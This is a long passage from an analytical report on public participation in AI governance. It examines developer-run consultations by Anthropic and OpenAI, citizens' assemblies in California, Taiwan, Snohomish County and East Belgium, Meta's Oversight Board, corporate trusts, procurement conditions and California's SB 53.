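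To compare the public's views with its rules, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure probably overstates how closely the Model Spec matches the public's views. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement.

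OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But no researcher can read hundreds of thousands of rankings, so larger surveys will rely more on automation, which carries its own risk of distortion. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's.

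Staff then decided which proposals to adopt. OpenAI says that changes to its highest-level rules are the least likely to succeed. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary, reproduces one change that was adopted. The Model Spec already allowed persuasive political content if it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording clarified that this meant content for a broad audience, about any politician, party or campaign.

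Many participants also wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said was in line with its intentions, but it delayed this until it had better safeguards.

The refusal over political content was reasonable, because participants judged one response at a time and were not asked to consider what might happen if a campaign sent ten million tailored messages. The exercise has two larger gaps. OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, so nobody checked that the new wording expressed what participants meant. OpenAI also reported changes to a document without measuring whether ChatGPT then answered differently.

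### Newer exercises

The Stanford lab planned a joint forum for autumn 2025 with several companies, including Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Its subject was AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as making purchases. Siu says it was meant to show companies what users want from agents, build trust and help develop industry standards. A company can suppress a result from a joint forum less easily than one from its own survey, because the other companies have seen it. But the companies Siu names do not include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

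Other recent work collects people's preferences as data for researchers and developers, without asking participants to agree on a rule. OpenAI has released CoVal, a dataset in which members of the public wrote down what a model should do and avoid in response to particular prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences vary much more than models' responses. The researchers released 233,319 comparisons between responses through Facebook's data page, so any developer can train on them. Once a developer mixes such data with its other training data, participants have little chance of finding out what their answers changed.

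Anthropic ran the largest of these consultations in 2025, when an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Landemore wants developers to use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. She accepts that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that developers would control the models summarising the answers, so she proposes slower deliberation between people to correct the first draft drawn from those answers. Even a very large survey of users would miss many people affected by AI, such as an illustrator who has lost commissions to it and refuses to use it.

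### What staff inside the companies report

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) draws on interviews with nine people who worked on public participation in commercial AI companies and three outside experts. The company staff saw public participation as a way to make technology benefit society, but companies did it only occasionally and had no shared standards for it. It took a lot of time and money, managers had other priorities, and commercial secrecy limited what staff could share. Some staff were also cut off from the teams building the products, so even a well-run consultation could produce a report that no engineer planned to use.

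General-purpose models also make it harder to decide whom to consult. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays can consult its patients and radiologists, but a developer whose model will write essays, give medical information and replace some translators has no obvious group to invite.

People who do this work also have insecure jobs. The institute points out that Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, and Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team six months earlier, while technology companies were calling for AI to become more democratic.

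Later research finds the same gap between what experts recommend and what companies do. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and the UN. The documents recommended involving outsiders for reasons that included giving affected communities more power over decisions, anticipating risks and enabling public scrutiny. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them, and found that companies consulted people mainly to please customers and comply with rules. Most respondents came from a paid survey platform and worked in many industries, so the results describe ordinary commercial AI better than they describe the few frontier developers.

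*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects, mostly run by governments and civic groups, in which the public had a say. People usually helped define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and less often helped develop or train the model. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) argues that no community could realistically take part in training the largest models, which can cost more than a billion dollars. Anthropic's experiment suggests that cost is not the main barrier, since the team used the public's principles in the last stage of training and did not have to modify its training algorithms. But only Anthropic could do this, because no one else had the model.

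### Legitimacy without power

Critics call the worst of these exercises "participation washing", in which an organisation involves people to look democratic but keeps every decision for itself. In a review of this literature, Elmqvist and colleagues cite a study that places recent projects on the planner Sherry Arnstein's ladder, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Most of the projects informed or consulted people, and few shared decisions with them.

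The developers' consultations fit that description. The company chooses the topic, the participants and the wording, interprets the answers, decides which to act on, and can stop consulting at any time. The choice of topic matters most. Anthropic and OpenAI asked how a chatbot should respond to users, but not whether to release a model, how fast to build the next one, or what they owed to people whose work their models replaced. The illustrator could have voted for principle 6 on the public's list, that AI should not "dismiss the human process of creativity", but she had no vote on whether Anthropic could train on her drawings.

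Some people who run these exercises share the concern. Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not cover a company's organisational and governance decisions and could do harm by distracting from them. Siu, who has organised forums for Meta, writes that voluntary experiments are not enough.

Developers mainly defend consultations by saying that public input improves their products. Anthropic's experiment reduced bias without making the model less capable, but this is one result from a model now several generations old. There is better evidence that consultations reveal things staff have missed. OpenAI found ambiguous passages in its rules. Zhang and colleagues found that models offer a narrower range of responses than people want, which a small team with similar backgrounds might never notice.

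Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* also argues for public consultation on principle, because a small number of developers set the values of AI models and the public has had little opportunity to contribute. This is a good reason, but critics make the same complaint, and adopting one principle out of 75 does little to address it.

Both sides could be right, since a company can learn a great deal from people without giving them any power, as car makers do when they test designs on drivers. The developers' case is weakest on how they handle disagreement. They can fairly say that their consultations reveal it, but Anthropic kept only the principles that both groups supported, OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and the company still decides the questions that divide people.

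### A record of uptake

Better evidence could show whether these exercises share any power. A developer would need to record what it intended to do before it asked anyone, since carrying out an existing plan is not uptake. It would then publish what people recommended, what it decided on each point and why, and how the released model's behaviour changed. Anthropic and OpenAI have each done part of this:

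| What the record needs | Anthropic, 2023–24 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's position beforehand | Its existing constitution was public | The Model Spec was public, but changes already under way were not |
| What participants said | Published, with names removed | Published |
| A decision on each proposal, with reasons | Reported one adoption, without reasons for leaving out the rest | Described adopted changes and gave reasons for the main refusals |
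| The effect on a released model | Credited the new principle with reducing bias, without isolating its effect | Reported changes to the rules only |

The most informative cases would be those where the public wanted something the developer had not planned and would rather not do. Suppose several consultations produced 20 such cases. If the developer followed the public in eight of them, including some that cost it money or delayed a product, it would be hard to accuse the developer of participation washing. The critics would be right if it adopted only proposals that required no extra spending or delay.

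The number of refusals alone would not settle the question, because a developer that accepted every popular proposal would do a poor job of protecting people outside the sample. OpenAI, for example, turned down tailored political content to protect people who had not taken part in the survey. An independent reader would have to judge whether the developer's reasons were good and whether it applied them consistently, including when they went against its commercial interests.

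Measuring the effect on a model is easier. The developer could train two versions that differ only in the new rule and test them on questions that someone else wrote in advance. It should repeat the test on later models, because rules change. With a record of these tests, a disabled person who uses Claude could find out what happened to principle 14 when Anthropic rewrote the constitution.

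## Citizens' assemblies on AI held outside the companies

When a developer consults the public, it chooses the question. Governments, universities and campaign groups have begun to run their own consultations, including citizens' assemblies. In these assemblies, lay people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. An outside convener can ask what AI companies owe to the people they harm, a question Anthropic and OpenAI did not ask in their surveys. But the convener cannot retrain a model, so the results matter only if someone with power over developers acts on them.

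### California, Snohomish County and Geneva

In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom opened Engaged California, a state programme for online public discussion, to every resident and asked for their views on AI. The state had tried out the programme after the Los Angeles fires, when thousands of people helped identify what the recovery needed. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the three themes with the most support were holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how AI can be used. One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before releasing them, and another wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box".

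These demands would burden developers more than anything they have adopted from their own consultations. Newsom's office said the recommendations would "help guide" policy, which doesn't commit it to any specific action. California had also passed its main law on frontier AI the year before, so a governor could easily present existing policy as a response to the public. To show that it had used the recommendations, the state would have to name a decision it changed because of them.

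In August 2025, a local radio station reported that some governments in Washington state were using AI without clear policies. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, then asked 40 residents, chosen by lot, how the county should use AI. They met over three weekends and discussed bias, accuracy, the environmental effects of data centres, and how AI could make county services more efficient. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they spent more than 1,000 hours in total and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

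The county received the recommendations and can carry out many of them alone, because it decides which software its staff use. That makes the assembly matter more than one that addresses a distant company. But New America mentions no duty to respond, which would require the county to accept each recommendation or publicly explain its refusal by a deadline. The assembly's narrow question also left out most of what developers decide. A county can stop its staff from using a chatbot to screen benefit claims, but it has no say in how the chatbot's maker trains the next model.

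The third exercise, the Citizens' Track on AI, is still mainly a campaign for local assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation that would feed into international talks. About 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the British group Connected by Data runs it for now. It launched a white paper and held events in Geneva in July 2026, around the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* reproduces the white paper's summary, which argues that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash unless affected people help to shape it.

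Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had described several ways to build such a channel. In one, partners around the world would hold local dialogues following a common plan, and a global report would combine the findings. Another would create an expert group with money to commission discussions from existing assemblies. For instance, a standing assembly on climate change could discuss AI's environmental effects, so no one would have to recruit a new panel.

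On 31 July, the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, due in May 2027. Governments do not have to adopt or answer them. In September, the campaign was still designing a toolkit for its community assemblies, so it had little to submit through a citizens' channel, although the idea of one had won attention.

| | Engaged California | Snohomish County | Citizens' Track on AI |
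|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | State government | County government, with civic groups | Civil society groups and universities |
| Who takes part | Any resident who wants to | 40 residents chosen by lot | Members of planned community assemblies |
| Question | What AI policy should achieve | How the county should use AI | How citizens can take part in global AI talks |
| Who receives the results | The governor and state agencies | The county | The UN and its member governments |
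| What they promised | To let the results "help guide" policy | No announced duty to respond | Nothing |

### Open invitations and lotteries

Anyone can take part in an open exercise like California's, but people with strong views or a commercial interest are more likely to do so. Newsom's announcement did not give the number of participants, and even a very large number would not make the volunteers typical of the state. Polls are better at reaching a typical sample. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of US adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The results varied partly because the questions were worded differently. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of how people might judge particular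 proposals.

An open exercise is useful for collecting proposals and complaints that officials had not thought of, but somebody then has to summarise them. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions cannot yet properly govern deliberation that relies on AI. Weinberg's organisation, Carnegie California, helped the state develop Engaged California, so this criticism comes from an insider rather than an opponent of such programmes.

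A lottery reduces self-selection, but people can still refuse the invitation. For a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, started with 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had drawn at random. Taiwan's government wanted advice on deepfake advertisements when scammers were using fake videos of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, to take millions of dollars from people. It began by sending 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers. Thousands of people volunteered, a few per cent of those invited, and a second lottery chose 447 who matched the population.

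The 447 participants met online in 44 groups of about ten, and software combined their proposals the same day. They proposed that platforms label unsigned advertisements as probable scams and pay for losses from unauthorised deepfakes, and that the government slow traffic to services that refused to comply. About 85% agreed with the proposals, and parliament passed a law with support from several parties. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, reports that such advertisements had fallen by 94% by 2025.

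This is the clearest case in which an assembly on AI led to binding rules for companies. However, Tang ran the ministry responsible and is describing its success. Police work or changes by the platforms may also explain part of the fall. Conditions were favourable too, since almost nobody defends scam advertisements and platforms must obey Taiwan's laws to do business there. A decision to slow frontier AI would divide people much more, and no single parliament could enforce it everywhere.

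Supporters also hope that assemblies will restore trust in government. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose 2026) cites Tang's finding that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But voters changed the governing party in between, and Taiwan then handled the first year of the pandemic unusually well, so public participation can explain only part of the rise. The political scientist Yanina Welp argues in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism* (2026) that such small panels are not a way to restore trust. Her view seems more realistic for one-off events, because most residents of Snohomish County have never met any of the 40 panelists.

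### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that agreement between chief executives will not stop the race. Each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the United States and China fear the same of each other.

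Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game theory problem from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave and catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. The hunters prefer to cooperate and give up only if they expect somebody else to, whereas each player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting whatever the others do.

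Trust matters because a developer may be willing to slow down only if it expects its rivals to do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that it values a joint slowdown at 4, racing at 3, and slowing down alone at 0. If *p* is the probability that its rivals slow down too, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, which is better than racing only if *p* is above 75%. Above that level, the developer has reason to slow down even if nobody forces it to.

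According to the essay, that confidence would require verification and a witness that every side believes. Outside evaluators could verify whether each developer keeps to the agreed pace. But developers engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they use, so a rival company has little reason to rely on them, and a rival government has even less. For the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier developers and national governments. It would consider how fast frontier AI should advance. It would have no means of coercion, so its authority would come from being believed.

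The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a government values winning alone at 5, more than the joint slowdown, it has a reason to race even when it fully trusts its rivals. Hendrix reports that President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that he sees the race this way. An assembly can reassure a government about its rivals' behaviour, but it would first have to persuade Trump's government that winning is worth less than it thinks.

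### Whether it could work

Assemblies could ask the public about goals and values and leave technical questions to experts, which would address the objection that lay people cannot judge whether a safety test is sound. In an August essay, Landemore proposes a constitution for AI based on public input about its purpose and limits. Rose, who has worked on governance at Meta and now works at IBM, proposes a similar division in which the public sets values and priorities and experts work out how to apply them. The Danish consensus conferences support this approach, since their panels could question experts who disagreed.

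The pace of AI development is a harder subject for a citizens' assembly than its purpose. Lay people are as entitled as anyone to decide how much danger they would accept in return for earlier medical advances. But to decide how fast development should go, they would also have to know how much danger a given slowdown removes, and experts disagree about this. Developers also hold much of the evidence and redact what outsiders may publish. If an assembly could not see that evidence, its conclusions about pace would be unreliable, however well it deliberated.

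A second difficulty is that nobody would have to obey the assembly. Landemore accepts this in the August essay and compares her proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She adds that states and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable arrangements for computing power and chips. That threat would worry many countries, but it is weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips. The declaration also took decades to gain its influence, and the assembly would have to influence an AI race that is already under way.

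Tang proposes deciding in advance how the results will be used. In a July 2026 talk in Tokyo, transcribed by archive.tw (2026), Tang called for an "engagement contract" that tells participants exactly whom their input will affect and how. On Tang's own website, the contract also includes deadlines, named officials and money set aside beforehand. The contract limits the public's power as well. Tang said a government should promise in advance not to censor everything online, even if a popular vote demanded it.

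President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the 150 members of France's climate convention "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. A contract with deadlines would have made it harder for the government to do this quietly. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so a global assembly on the pace of AI development would need signatures from the US and Chinese governments or from the developers themselves.

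A citizens' assembly can draw its members from the whole world. In 2021, the organisers of the Global Assembly on the climate crisis recruited 100 people by picking places at random, weighted by population, and asking local groups to find candidates there. A random sample of 100 people would on average include about 18 from India, 17 from China and four from the United States, and would have a 43% chance of including nobody from Britain. Americans might object to having about four seats when most of the leading developers are American, but representing the world's people equally would give them about that many.

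Independence from governments would be harder to achieve than a fair sample. Chinese members could not safely contradict their government in public, and officials in Washington would know it. If the American side suspected that 17 members were repeating Beijing's position, the assembly would fail at its one task under the stag hunt argument. In an August essay, Landemore defends imperfect representation by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. This defence is fair for a text that people can keep amending, but weaker for a judgement about pace that governments would have to trust within a year or two.

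Tang does not think a lottery is enough by itself either. In a conversation with OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, published by Taiwan's digital ministry (moda), Tang said that global deliberation should work at several levels and use three methods at once, including assemblies chosen by lot.

The last objection is speed. France's climate convention took nine months, longer than the gap between some generations of AI models. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already made the case for lotteries, and Landemore still thinks that face-to-face deliberation in as many countries as possible would be best if there were time. In case there is not, her August essay divides the work into three stages:

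1. The mass chatbot survey that she wants developers to run produces an interim draft within months. Organisers can break the results down by region, so that disagreements stay visible.
2. Participants discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, which the UN would convene, then confirms, changes or replaces the earlier text.

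If AI advances as fast as some people fear, the world would at least have the first draft. But that draft would come from the stage that developers control most, so it would offer less of the independence that Landemore and Tang consider essential than a later answer would.

Because an assembly takes weeks, it is better to hold one before its answer is needed. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do quickly in an emergency, and later review whether they acted legitimately. If a model escaped its developer's control, for example, officials could act without waiting for three weekends of discussion. They would already know which measures the public had accepted, and would expect to be held accountable for going further.

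### Canada's dispute over seats

Another way to represent the public is to give seats to organised groups. On 2 October 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on the country's AI strategy. Its members include researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, executives and experts in AI safety. The same month, campaigners complained in AI by All's open letter *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society* that no seat was clearly reserved for civil society or community organisations. They asked for representation of trade unions, disabled people, young people and human rights groups, among others, and a separate arrangement for Indigenous peoples.

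The letter calls for permanent participation rather than a lottery, and criticises a 30-day national consultation that the government held in autumn 2025. An organisation with a seat can learn the subject over several years, notice when the government ignores its advice, and tell its members. A citizens' assembly usually disperses after its report, as the Danish panels did. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related criticism that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation. It recommends studying lasting publics and how they shape what people do together instead.

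A lottery would be the wrong way to represent Indigenous peoples, even if the panel were large enough to include several Indigenous members, because a few people chosen by lot could not negotiate for their nations. The letter asks the government to deal with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments as nations, under the constitution and a law on Indigenous rights.

One problem with reserved seats is that somebody has to decide which groups get them, and the groups that signed the letter are natural candidates. A union's representative may speak for members with secure jobs and overlook freelancers, much as the Farm Bureau spoke for prosperous farmers. An illustrator who has lost commissions may belong to no organisation, but a lottery could pick her. A council with a seat for every group on the letter's list would either be very large or leave each group outnumbered by people from business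 and research.

In another transcript on archive.tw, Tang describes a compromise between the two. Tang says that Taiwan now holds an assembly for each category of AI risk and includes the people whom that kind of system has harmed. An assembly on AI and creative work could choose its members by lot from illustrators, translators and others whose income has fallen, including those without a union. The government would still decide who counts as harmed, a power that Canada's campaigners want their own government to share.

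## Powers that oblige a developer to answer

A seat on a council or a place in a citizens' assembly lets people speak to a developer, but the developer can still ignore them. Several tools can force it to answer. The mildest is a duty to give reasons for refusing a recommendation, and the strongest is a law that lets a regulator block a model's release. Most of these tools give power to officials, trustees or appointed experts, and few give any to affected members of the public, such as illustrators or parents.

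### Being consulted and being able to object

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that companies that invite the public to take part should also let outsiders contest their decisions. The company picks the question in a consultation, whereas people contesting a decision choose which one to challenge, often after it has begun to affect them. Ideally, someone who didn't make the decision hears the objection.

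In their account, contestability has three conditions. People must be able to organise, because a company can easily ignore a single complaint. Several bodies must share power, so that each can check the others. And the public needs information that does not come from the company alone.

Suppose a parent thinks a chatbot encouraged her son to hide his distress from his family. In a consultation like OpenAI's 2025 survey, she could rank four responses to a similar prompt. To contest the company's rules for teenagers, she would have to find other parents, learn how the company tested the chatbot on such conversations, and take her complaint to a body that could order a change.

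Existing complaint routes mostly serve individuals. A user can flag a bad answer, and some countries let people demand human review of an automated decision. Group lawsuits are harder to bring. Some courts require proof of a concrete injury, which rules out suing over a danger before it causes harm, and lawyers have little reason to take a case with low expected damages. Campaigners sometimes win changes through publicity, but Cohen and Suzor cite research showing that companies pay more attention to groups that bring in revenue, which puts people such as illustrators who refuse to use AI at a disadvantage.

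### A duty to respond in East Belgium

The German-speaking community in eastern Belgium has fewer than 80,000 residents and its own parliament. In 2019, that parliament voted unanimously to set up a permanent citizens' council and accepted a duty to respond to the assemblies that the council calls. The council's 24 members serve for 18 months. They choose subjects and, for each one, call a separate assembly of 25 to 50 residents, drawn by lot, to make recommendations. Any resident can propose a subject with the support of 100 others.

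Parliament then has to deal with the recommendations in a set order:

1. The assembly presents them to a parliamentary committee in public, and discusses them with its members and the responsible minister.
2. The committee and the minister state in writing what they will do about each recommendation, and give reasons for any they reject.
3. Assembly members discuss this reply with the politicians at a second public meeting.
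4. A later meeting, normally within a year, reviews what the government has carried out.

Parliament can reject everything the panel proposes, as long as it explains why. It could not have promised to adopt the proposals, because Belgium's constitution does not let it hand its lawmaking power to a panel.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, an essay on sharing control of AI companies, cites the council as evidence that such bodies can be effective and popular. The record supports the narrower claim that the council's assemblies get public answers. Those on care, inclusive schooling and housing each received one, while Denmark's lay panel on environmental economics never did. Counting accepted proposals would overstate the assemblies' influence, because a government finds it easiest to accept proposals that fit its existing plans. The council also works on subjects that the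 local parliament controls, in a community small enough that politicians may well meet assembly members in daily life.

A developer under the same duty to respond could reply with a vague statement about balancing many considerations. Voters in East Belgium can punish politicians for an empty answer, but the public can't punish a company that way. The duty therefore needs someone who can judge whether an answer is good enough and send it back if it isn't.

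### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can require Meta to respond and, within limits, give it orders. Since 2020 the Board has reviewed Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Board and added $150 million in 2022, so Meta cannot stop the members' pay after an unwelcome ruling. This protection is temporary, since the trust will eventually need more money and Meta is the obvious source. Meta also chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it pick the other founding members.

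A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Oversight Board to review a decision, and Meta can refer cases itself. If the Board rules that a post should come down or go back up, Meta has to comply within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may reject but must respond to publicly within 60 days.

A 2023 case shows the difference between the Oversight Board's power to give Meta orders and its power to make recommendations. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video, which Meta left up as newsworthy. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

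The Board has made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count at the end of 2025, Meta had carried out or reported progress on about three-quarters of them. That is a better record than any developer's consultation has. But some recommendations were only for clearer wording or better notices to users, which required little of Meta, and a board that wants a high adoption rate can learn to recommend what the company will accept. Meta also keeps control of its largest decisions. In January 2025, it loosened its rules on hate speech and ended outside fact-checking in the United States. The Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily but could not reverse them.

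Users can appeal to the Board, but it does not have to hear their cases. By the end of 2021, it had received more than 1.1 million appeals and decided 20 cases, about one for every 55,000 appeals. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, writes that the Board often seems to choose cases that are in the news, and that its members, mostly elite lawyers, former policymakers and civil society leaders, have no direct connection to users.

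Facebook had earlier let users vote directly on its policies. From 2009, a vote was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In the final vote, in 2012, 88% of voters opposed the company's proposals, but only about 670,000 of its billion users voted, so the result wasn't binding and Facebook abolished the voting system. A company that sets the turnout threshold can make a binding vote almost impossible to achieve.

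The Board's design would also be much less effective at an AI developer. When Meta restores a post, the person who wrote it benefits. Correcting one chatbot answer after the conversation has ended helps almost nobody, because the same model is talking to millions of other people. To make a difference, an AI board would need binding power over the model's rules and training, which is the kind of power Meta kept for itself.

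### Trustees, employees and shareholders

Some developers have set up checks within the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, holds special shares that let its trustees elect some of the company's directors and, over time, a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They can replace directors who neglect the company's public mission, but they do not decide whether to release a model.

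A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on its 2023 public consultation, calls the trust a promising early step but says its ability to withstand shareholder pressure is unproven. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, a sale that may increase this pressure.

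OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows how formal control can fail. The nonprofit board that oversaw the business used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to resign, investors objected, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. Cohen and Suzor point out that the board had not given the people affected clear, persuasive reasons. They think a body that can simply remove the other side has little incentive to explain itself. Better reasons might have won over some of the staff, but employees and investors could still have taken their talent and money elsewhere.

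*Shared Code* suggests ways to spread control more widely:

- **Employee shares with extra votes.** The biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks gave its employees shares with ten times the normal voting power.
- **A stakeholder council.** Experts and members of the public would take turns serving on it. It could hold a seat on the company's board or have a contract with the company, and its decisions might or might not be binding.
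- **A golden share.** An outside organisation would hold a single share with the right to stop specific violations of the company's mission.

Employees know the most but may own shares that will be worth more if the next model is released on time. A golden share is harder to override, but how well it works depends on how precisely the company's founding documents define a violation. Investors are wary of such structures, and a company that has already raised billions has less freedom to adopt them than a new one.

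None of this gives an outsider a right to object. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where it is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. At a listed company of Anthropic's size, those suing must together own about $2 million in shares. The stakeholder council comes closest to including the public, but the company would have to agree to create it.

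### Conditions on government purchases

A government can require things of its suppliers that the law does not. Frazier, a legal scholar, proposes using this power to give the public a say in model constitutions like Claude's.

Under this plan, a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 representative Americans, selected at random, would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. It would choose three constitutions from those submitted by developers, research organisations and members of the public. A submission from the public would need 100,000 electronic signatures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would analyse the submissions and test models trained on them, but would not choose among them. Any developer that wanted the federal contracts covered by the plan would have to train its models on one of the three chosen constitutions. If AI advanced so far that a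 constitution no longer worked, CAISI could recall the Council and suggest amendments.

A developer could avoid the federal standard by giving up government contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, partly because companies and nonprofits would also come to prefer models that met the standard. That may be optimistic, given that Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million in early 2026 by refusing the US Defense Department's demand that it drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The dispute also shows that officials can use purchasing power to remove safeguards as easily as to add them.

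A developer could also meet the condition by training a model on a constitution that the model then fails to follow. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal legislation, proposes a different purchasing rule that would bar agencies from using frontier models that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that rule relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Frazier's plan has a similar problem, because checking a model against a long statement of values is probably harder than testing whether it can help someone build a weapon.

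The signature rule would give organised members of the public a right to propose a text, although 100,000 signatures are far easier for a national campaign to collect than for a group of parents. An individual's chance of a seat would be less than one in two million. Neither route would help someone who thought a model was breaking the constitution its developer had adopted. As a remedy, Cohen and Suzor suggest letting public interest groups go to court over the terms of government AI contracts. The parents' group could then object even if the agency that bought the model preferred not to.

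### California's SB 53 and SB 813

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

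*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) sums up the law's logic in its title. Companies design their own safety practices because they know the technology best, and government bodies check their claims. This produces evidence for later laws without locking in today's methods. But it also lets a developer avoid demanding duties by writing a weak framework, since the state can punish it for breaking its own rules but not for choosing weak ones.

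SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for anyone, not only a developer, to report a critical safety incident, but it gives people who report incidents no right to a reply. The law also covers a narrow set of harms, since it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The parent's complaint about her son would almost certainly not be covered.

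SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would originally have had the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given a developer a defence if someone later sued over an injury. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. Supporters saw the legal protection as a reward for developers that submitted to outside checks. But the original bill would have left the public worse off, because injured people would have found it harder to win in court against a certified developer and would have had no say in the certification.

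In November 2026, California unveiled stronger proposals, which Hashim and colleagues report include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

### Three federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced one of the main contenders, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have required independent audits and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it would also have created a public register of the largest developers and required them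 to report incidents within 72 hours.

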